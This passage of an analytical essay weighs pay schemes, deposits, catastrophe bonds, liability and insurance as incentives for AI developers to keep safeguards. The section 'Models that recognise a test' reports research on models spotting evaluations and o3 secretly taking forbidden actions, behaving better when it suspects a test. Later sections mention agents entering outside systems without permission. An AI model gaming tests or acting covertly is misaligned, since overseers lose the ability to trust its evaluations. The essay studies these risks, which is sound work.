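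Barron and colleagues analyze this kind of behavior in general. Their agent works, sees roughly how the work is turning out, and can then add any gamble that leaves the average result unchanged. He gambles wherever his pay is convex, meaning that a gain in results would raise his pay by more than an equal loss would lower it. Pay is convex in the case of the quiet fix, because a small improvement saves the whole reward and further deterioration doesn't reduce pay.

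If the agent is risk neutral and has limited liability, no contract is better for the principal than a linear one, in which each dollar of harm reduces pay by the same amount. The agent then gains nothing by gambling. If gambling costs the agent something, pay can rise slightly faster as results improve without tempting the agent to gamble.

A straight-line reward has to keep falling until harm reaches its worst possible level. If the reward is to fall by even one cent for each dollar of harm, and the harm could reach $10 trillion, the reward must start at $100 billion. Barron and colleagues find that as the worst possible result gets worse, the cost of motivating the agent without encouraging gambles grows without limit, and the principal settles for less effort. If courts make it pay, the developer in the invented example already loses a dollar for each dollar of harm up to $1 trillion.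 For it to keep losing a dollar per dollar of harm up to $10 trillion, the state would have to promise it $9 trillion.

Carey and Sun view pay with a floor and a cap more favorably, partly because the manager in their model only chooses between two given projects, so shareholders can set the floor and cap to suit those projects. In the model of Barron and colleagues, the agent can construct any gamble and would soon find one that exploits the floor. A developer with hundreds of safeguards to adjust is probably more like that agent than like the manager.

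### Transocean's best year for safety

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. Nine of them worked for Transocean, the company that owned the rig. Managers from Transocean and BP, which had hired the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work.

In its proxy statement the following spring, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". It judged safety by the rate of recordable incidents and by how severe they could have been. Its executives received two-thirds of their target safety bonus. After public criticism, senior executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

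Transocean could reach this result without hiding anything, because a company that counts incidents across a whole fleet can improve its average in the same year that one rig explodes. A board can overrule such a formula, and Transocean's board had done so a year earlier, when it withheld executives' bonuses after four workers died. But a board can also be lenient, so executives can't be sure in advance how much pay a disaster will cost them.

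Hopkins and Maslen (2015) found in *Risky Rewards* that the safety part of a yearly bonus in hazardous industries usually depended on injury rates, which mostly reflect slips, falls and other common accidents and give little warning of an explosion. Long-term bonuses, which can be worth much more, depended on shareholder returns and largely left out major accidents. They recommend that companies tie pay to the control of major hazards. An AI company could make the same mistake by basing bonuses on how rarely its chatbot gives offensive answers.

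### Models that recognise a test

A reward for passing a test has a further weakness if an AI model can tell when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

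Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that training OpenAI's o3 model not to take forbidden actions secretly reduced the share of tests in which it did so from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But after this training, the model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and such reasoning made secret actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. The AISI exercises of July 2026 left the same doubt about newer models.

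The developer doesn't have to intend any of this. If it trains a model repeatedly until the model passes, it may be teaching the model to recognise the test. In the earlier example of a yearly test, a developer without the safeguard failed half the time, and a $200 million reward was enough to make keeping the safeguard worthwhile. If the model recognised half of the tests and behaved well in those, the developer would fail a quarter of the time, and the reward would have to double to $400 million. If the model recognised every test, no reward for passing would give the developer a reason to keep the safeguard.

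## What could be offered to AI developers

No leading AI laboratory appears to pay its executives or staff for avoiding serious incidents. In a disaster, they would mostly lose the value of their shares, which they have growing opportunities to sell.

### How the laboratories pay people now

The fullest information comes from Anthropic, which filed a prospectus for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, received about $18 million in 2025, including $9.3 million in stock units and $4 million in options. The stock units become his in quarterly instalments if the listing goes ahead. A second Financial Express article reports that the finance chief's newest units depend on the listing and on his staying with the company. Neither article mentions pay that an executive would lose after a serious incident, though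 the nearly 440-page prospectus may contain such a term. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a bonus for avoiding them would probably have made the news.

Less is public about OpenAI, which submitted its own filing confidentially in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, chief executive Sam Altman owns no shares in the company and reportedly earns about $76,000 a year, while co-founder Greg Brockman has a stake valued at nearly $30 billion.

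Outside assessors have given little attention to executive pay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including whistleblowing, outside testing and payments to people who find security flaws. Judging by their titles, none of the indicators covers executive pay.

Legal duties mostly concern documentation and testing. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse and Valet, 2024) describes European rules that forbid some uses of AI, require documentation and testing, and make producers liable for harm. In the United States, *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) finds that the federal government strongly favors deregulation and that there is little support for new mandates. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked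 numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. None of the duties described in these sources makes anyone's pay depend on whether an incident occurs.

### Why shares are a poor substitute

Shares are not a substitute for a no-disaster reward, even though a catastrophe would make them worthless. They give an executive the same interest as the other shareholders, who gain in the invented example when the developer drops the $200 million safeguard. Suppose she owns 3 percent of the developer, a stake of $30 billion. If she drops the safeguard, her share of the saving is $6 million, while her expected loss rises by one ten-thousandth of $30 billion, or $3 million. Doubling her holding would double both figures, so she would still gain.

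The $1 trillion that this developer can lose is now a realistic figure. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that people familiar with the matter expect Anthropic to be valued at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. But victims of a disaster could collect far less than shareholders would lose. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $901 billion.

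Share sales also shorten the time that people have money at stake in the company. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about $4.7 billion of stock in April 2026. After the listing, eligible staff may sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day and another 35 percent once the company publishes its 2026 results. Each of the seven founders intends to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing. According to Mint, a founder can then part with 98 percent of the shares held at that date and still vote on how to use the special share that controls the company. A founder could therefore help run Anthropic for years with very little money left in it.

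Shares that an executive can't yet sell work better, but the sums are small compared with the risk. Amodei had 1,717,000 unvested units at the end of 2025, worth about $127 million at the $74 a share that Mint assumes for the listing. By the basic condition, the threat of losing them all would deter him from a decision that added 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe only if he stood to gain less than $12,700 from it.

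### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The conflict of interest is strongest for the people who judge whether a model is safe to release. If they hold shares, a warning that stops the release may cost them a lot of money. The company could pay them in cash instead. If an evaluator earns $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in shares, replacing the shares with cash costs $600,000 a year. For a team of 50, that is $30 million a year, which a company that can raise billions can afford.

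Paying evaluators in cash rather than shares seems right, provided that the company clearly defines who counts as an evaluator. There are reasonable objections. A warning is more believable when the evaluator loses money by giving it. Evaluators who are paid like everyone else may also find it easier to keep their colleagues' trust, which matters when they ask those colleagues to abandon a launch. But a company that takes warnings seriously only when they hurt the person giving them has a worse problem than how it pays evaluators. Senior executives, who also decide about releases, would still hold shares.

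Anthropic already treats the trustees who elect many of its directors this way. Financial Express reports that one trustee receives a fixed annual fee. The directors, however, will receive $325,000 a year in stock as well as $100,000 in cash.

Cash doesn't reward evaluators for a year without incidents, and probably shouldn't. An evaluator who lost a bonus whenever the company recorded an incident would have a new reason to overlook incidents.

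### Catastrophe bonds

Most proposals for putting more money at stake would apply to the developer as a firm. They differ a good deal in who gains from a year without a catastrophic failure.

With the catastrophe bonds described earlier, the investors gain, since they keep the developer's yearly fee, called a coupon. AI Frontiers starts from the expected loss of 2 percent a year and adds four to six times as much again for uncertainty:

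2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

The article assumes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. Together their $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Investors would expect to lose $7 million to $10 million a year, so they would keep at least $40 million of the $50 million on average.

The cover is at most $500 million, compared with the $1 trillion that the developer in the invented example can already lose. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Buying $1 trillion of cover at a premium of 10 percent would cost $100 billion a year, about three times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

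The developer's own gain comes from a safety index. Independent assessors would rate each developer, and a better rating would lower the coupon it pays. Suppose the best-rated developer's coupon were 4 percentage points lower than the worst-rated developer's. On $100 million of cover, a fifth of the market, the best-rated developer would save $4 million a year, which would not pay for a $200 million safeguard. To supply the missing $100 million of incentive, each developer would need $2.5 billion of cover.

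That sum is attainable and far below $1 trillion, because the discount depends on what the assessors observe and the developer gets it every year. But assessors who can't see the developer's safeguard would set the same coupon with or without it. The bond would also cover part of the bill in any disaster that the developer could have paid for on its own.

The bonds may therefore be most useful for the information they reveal about risk. Developers would have to publish measures of risk and accept outside audits before anyone would buy, and AI Frontiers adds that a failure to sell at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. The price would also reflect the timing of investors' losses. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down technology shares at the same time, so investors would demand a higher return or bet against those shares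 to protect themselves.

### Damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI, with punitive damages when an accident shows that the developer had risked a catastrophe too large to insure. The developer would pay nothing until something went wrong on a small scale. In his example, an AI system runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company would pay ordinary damages to compensate them, and punitive damages for using a system that deceives people, since a more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

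Developers pay no damages in a year without a near miss or a catastrophe. The size of the damages needed depends on how common near misses are. Suppose they are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes and have the same causes. If dropping the safeguard then raises the yearly chance of a near miss by ten percentage points, damages of $1 billion would supply the missing $100 million incentive. If near misses are only ten times as common as catastrophes, the damages would have to be $100 billion. Weil accepts this limit. He estimates that 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe would let courts deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, while ten would probably be too few to deter the most extreme risks.

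Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also argues that events correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to identify, that courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently, and that developers might then decide good lawyers were a safer investment than good safeguards. The last point seems the strongest, because the developer and the court would be arguing about the probability of something that had never happened. Unlike a bonus, however, large damages would give injured people and their lawyers a reason to search for near misses that the developer would prefer to keep quiet.

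### Compulsory insurance and a fee in advance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), the first of three related proposals by Trout, would make developers alone liable, without proof of fault, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. It would also cap what they owe and require them to carry insurance. Trout argues that the developers who pull ahead are likely to be the ones who most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. An insurance premium turns an uncertain future loss into a definite yearly cost, which even developers who underestimate the danger have to pay.

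He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would produce little extra care. That may have been reasonable when the largest independent laboratories were worth less than the cap, but a cap has to rise with the value of the companies. A $200 billion cap would do harm if a developer had $1 trillion to lose, because its expected loss from dropping the safeguard would fall from $100 million to $20 million, unless the insurer made up the difference by inspecting the developer or charging it more.

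The insurer keeps the premium when nothing happens. In a 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout therefore asks when an insurer will work to prevent losses and when it will just make the policyholder less careful. He prefers a narrow insurance requirement to a broad one that covers everything. Under the narrow requirement, a single specialised insurer would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Since that insurer would have no competitors, it would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for and could insist on precautions without losing customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

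Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it covers. Premiums left over after a year with few claims would then belong to them, which makes this the insurance proposal closest to a no-disaster reward. However, as with the refunds in nuclear insurance, each developer's share would depend mostly on the other developers' luck in avoiding claims.

For risks that nobody can insure, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would equal the expected harm. A developer that added 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would therefore owe an extra $1 billion, so it would do better to spend $200 million on the safeguard. In a year without a catastrophe, the public would gain because the government would keep the fee.

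The risk is hard to estimate. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. Under certain conditions, each respondent does best by answering honestly. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore that developer's answer when setting its fee. But in the invented example, only the developer knows whether its safeguard is running, so the other experts would give the same estimate either way and the fee would not change.

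Trout would spend the fees on safety research that developers help to choose. The government would add more to a project that many developers support than to one with a single large backer. Under the usual matching formula, a project that received four contributions of $1 million each would end up with $16 million, while a project that received one contribution of $4 million would get no government money.

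### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that the other developers pay any damages the responsible firm cannot. Suppose there are four other developers, and each can also lose $1 trillion. If one developer drops its safeguard, its own expected loss is still only $100 million, but its rivals' combined expected loss rises by $400 million. A payment of $100 million would be enough to make the safeguard worth keeping, so the rivals would gain by paying the developer to keep it, or by pooling their safety research.

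No money changes hands in a year without a catastrophe. Rival developers gain a reason to watch one another, and they understand the technology better than most regulators. But they would still have to find out whether a competitor's safeguard was running, and the competitor has every reason to keep them out of its data centers. Friedman would allocate the shares by riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. A developer can't lower its share by running a safeguard that the formula leaves out.

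He also questions whether a firm should have to go bankrupt before its rivals pay. Requiring bankruptcy gives the firm as much to lose as possible, but bankruptcy could break up a team close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous buyer take over the firm's staff and technology. He suggests that if the rivals paid sooner, their money could be a loan to the firm.

### Milestones, tax credits and medals

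Other proposals would pay developers for safety work, whatever happens afterward. Rehse and Valet want the European Union to set a series of safety targets and pay a fixed sum to the first developer whose model reaches each one. They suggest measuring, for example, factual accuracy or resistance to experts who try to make the model misbehave. The model would also have to be useful, because the safest model is one that produces nothing.

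To decide how much to pay, officials would ask some of the registered developers what the smallest reward is that would make them compete, and how much they would pay for computer chips. Each would then have to buy chips at the price named by a developer that asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated the reward it needed would be matched with others whose plans really are expensive, and so would face a high price for chips. The method fails if the few firms that could win agree on their answers. The prize also goes only to the first to finish, so developers would still be racing, though toward safety.

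Arbel proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing and a presidential medal. He says the credits would change how a rich company divides its resources. As an example, he cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time but left the team with 1 to 2 percent. He concedes that it is hard to tell safety research from work that only makes a model more capable.

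One writer has more faith in prestige than in other rewards, because he thinks companies can't fake it. He points to an American program that awards a flag to workplaces with good safety systems, where injury rates are about half the industry average. But safe workplaces are the most likely to apply, so the figure doesn't show that the flag made them safer. A public ranking of AI models could also be gamed by any model that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them.

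Arbel suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent for customers who buy certified AI services. This could become a no-disaster reward, but the certificate would have to depend on incidents as well as on the tests he has in mind. A developer that lost its certificate after a serious incident would then lose much of the advantage the credit gave it over its rivals. Taxpayers would pay for the credit in every year without a disaster. If every Anthropic sale in the first nine months of 2026 had qualified, the credit would have come to $3.3 billion.

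### A bonus for one executive and a deposit for one firm

None of these proposals quite pays for the absence of disaster, but they contain most of the parts of a scheme that would. The two designs below use common events as triggers, because a reward based on catastrophe alone would need a stake of $20 billion for the executive and $2 trillion for the firm.

| | Executive | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $26 million for each year | $400 million deposited for each year |
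| Trigger | A serious control failure in a model the executive approved | Failing an unannounced yearly test |
| Loss | $20 million if the company reports it promptly, otherwise everything | The year's deposit |
| Holding period | Three years | Three years |
| Judge | An outside panel with access to the company's records | A public testing body, with appeal to a separate panel |
| After a quiet year | Shareholders pay the executive | The firm gets its own money back with interest |

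The executive again gains 1 percent of what the company saves, so skipping $200 million of work on containing AI agents brings her $2 million. If skipping that work also raises the yearly chance of a serious control failure by ten percentage points, then by the basic condition each failure has to cost her $20 million. The contract would define such a failure as an agent entering an outside system without permission, as happened several times in 2026.

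The developer must also have a reason to report a failure. If reporting costs the developer $20 million and the panel would discover four in five hidden failures, the penalty for a discovered concealment must exceed $25 million, so $26 million is enough. The penalty for a second failure in the same year should come out of the bonuses still held from earlier years, because the developer would otherwise have only $6 million left to lose.

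Three years is much longer than it took to uncover the incidents of 2026, and it leaves time for flaws to appear after release. If her annual discount rate is 10 percentage points higher than the shareholders', the bonus costs them about $35 million in today's money. That is a little over a quarter of the value of Amodei's unvested units at the assumed price, so a company could build such a bonus out of the kind of awards it already makes. It should hold the money in cash or government bonds rather than shares, because shares would rise if a rushed release succeeded.

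Shareholders would gain from this only if a control failure cost them more than roughly $2.3 billion, enough to cover both the containment work and the bonus. If they expect to lose less, a regulator would have to require it.

The panel's members should receive fixed fees and own no shares. This rules out company directors who receive stock, as Anthropic's do. Two existing bodies might appoint the panel, though neither is ideal. One is the foundation overseeing OpenAI. Fried, a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026), says the foundation retains veto rights on safety and security, but that the company might ask state officials to modify the underlying agreement. The other is the trust that elects many of Anthropic's directors. The commentator thezvi says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's founders and employees together can overrule it.

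The firm's deposit equals the $400 million reward calculated earlier for a yearly test that a careless developer fails only a quarter of the time. Each deposit stays in place for three years in case the firm turns out to have cheated, so the firm always has $1.2 billion tied up. If its investors want a return one percentage point higher than the deposit earns, the firm pays $12 million a year to prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June 2026 were more than a hundred times the deposit.

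A $400 million fine would give the same incentive as a deposit, but a developer could fight it in court for years. Forfeited deposits should go to safety research, perhaps through Trout's matching fund, so that neither the testing body nor the developer's rivals profit from a failure.

### When winning is worth more than the reward

Dropping a safeguard saves its cost, and in a race it may also save time. If the safeguard slows the developer enough to lower its chance of winning a $2 trillion market by one percentage point, dropping it adds another $20 billion in expected value.

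The deposit would have to rise from $400 million to about $80 billion a year. Three years' deposits would be held at once, and the total of about $240 billion is more than Anthropic's cash and investments. If the executive owns 1 percent of the shares, she expects to gain about $200 million from the faster release, so a failure would have to cost her about $2 billion instead of $20 million. A reward based on catastrophe alone would need a stake of $202 trillion, which is more than the $118 trillion the whole world produced last year.

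The figures are invented, but developers behave as if speed were very valuable. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when danger approaches, some citing their competitors' behavior. Thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as saying that he held back on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that they would come with or without him.

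Applying the same rule to every developer helps, because careful firms no longer fall behind openly careless ones. Developers are still tempted to cheat, since one that secretly drops the safeguard while the others keep it gains the $20 billion.

A better penalty grows with the prize. Suppose a developer that fails the test must delay its next release long enough to lower its chance of winning by five percentage points. That costs it $100 billion. Since a careless developer fails a quarter of the tests, its expected loss is $25 billion, which is more than it gains by cheating. Nobody has to raise or deposit the money, because the developer is risking its chance of winning.

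But this is closer to licensing than to a reward, and the state must be able to enforce it against every serious competitor. Weil warns that strict liability could drive developers to countries with weaker rules, and compulsory delays could do the same. A mistaken verdict would also be very expensive. If careful developers failed one test in a hundred by bad luck, each would expect to lose $1 billion a year, and they would lobby for a test nobody could fail.

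### When the money comes too late

Both designs pay out after three years, and many people at these companies may doubt that the money will matter much to them by then. They may be planning to leave, or may expect their company to have already won or failed. Some expect AI to change the economy so much that a bonus no longer matters.

Suppose the executive sees a 30 percent chance each year that the promised money will stop mattering to her. The chance that it still matters after three years is about 34 percent, so the bonus would have to be $76 million instead of $26 million. If she received it after one year, $37 million would be enough. A one-year wait would have been long enough to catch the incidents that came to light in 2026, but it would miss a flaw that first appears in a model's second year of use.

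A deposit has the same weakness, since a firm that doesn't care about getting its money back in three years won't mind losing it. The testing body could return most of the deposit as soon as the firm passes, and hold the rest in case the firm turns out to have cheated. Delaying a model's release is again the stronger penalty, because people with short horizons care a lot about the next few months.

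A bonus also motivates people less if they are already wealthy. A founder who has just sold $250 million of shares may hardly notice another $26 million. The engineer who runs the containment system probably would notice it, and a much smaller bonus would be enough for her because she gains less from cutting corners. But she may not have the authority to keep the safeguard.

### When nobody is left to collect

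Extinction is the hardest case for any of these payments. In the basic condition, a bonus the executive doesn't live to collect still counts as a loss, but it adds little to everything else she would lose. Suppose she would pay $20,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of her own death. The same chance of losing the $26 million bonus adds an expected loss of $2,600, for a total of $22,600. Dropping the safeguard earns her $2 million, so if she cares only about her own interests, she would still drop it.

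Most people would not knowingly risk everyone's life for $2 million. An executive who drops the safeguard anyway probably thinks that it does nothing, or that a rival will cause the catastrophe if she doesn't. Either way, she believes her decision hardly changes the danger, so a larger bonus would not change her mind. Because of Trout's winner's curse, such people are more likely than average to run the leading company.

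Financial markets won't make a developer account for the risk of extinction, because investors have no reason to charge extra for it. Thezvi remarks that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and its bonds "perform identically". The same is true of a catastrophe bond and a government bond. AI Frontiers expects its catastrophe bonds to make extinction less likely too, but they could do so only if the precautions that improve a developer's rating for smaller disasters also prevented extinction.

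Payments are useful only if they fall due while people are still alive. Trout notes that even governments could not pay after an existential catastrophe, but they can collect his fee before a model exists. A developer loses its deposit after a failed test, whether or not a catastrophe would have followed. Weil's damages work only if near misses happen well before the catastrophe and often enough to matter. If there are strong reasons to think such warnings will be rare, he would consider having a regulator approve advanced models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs.
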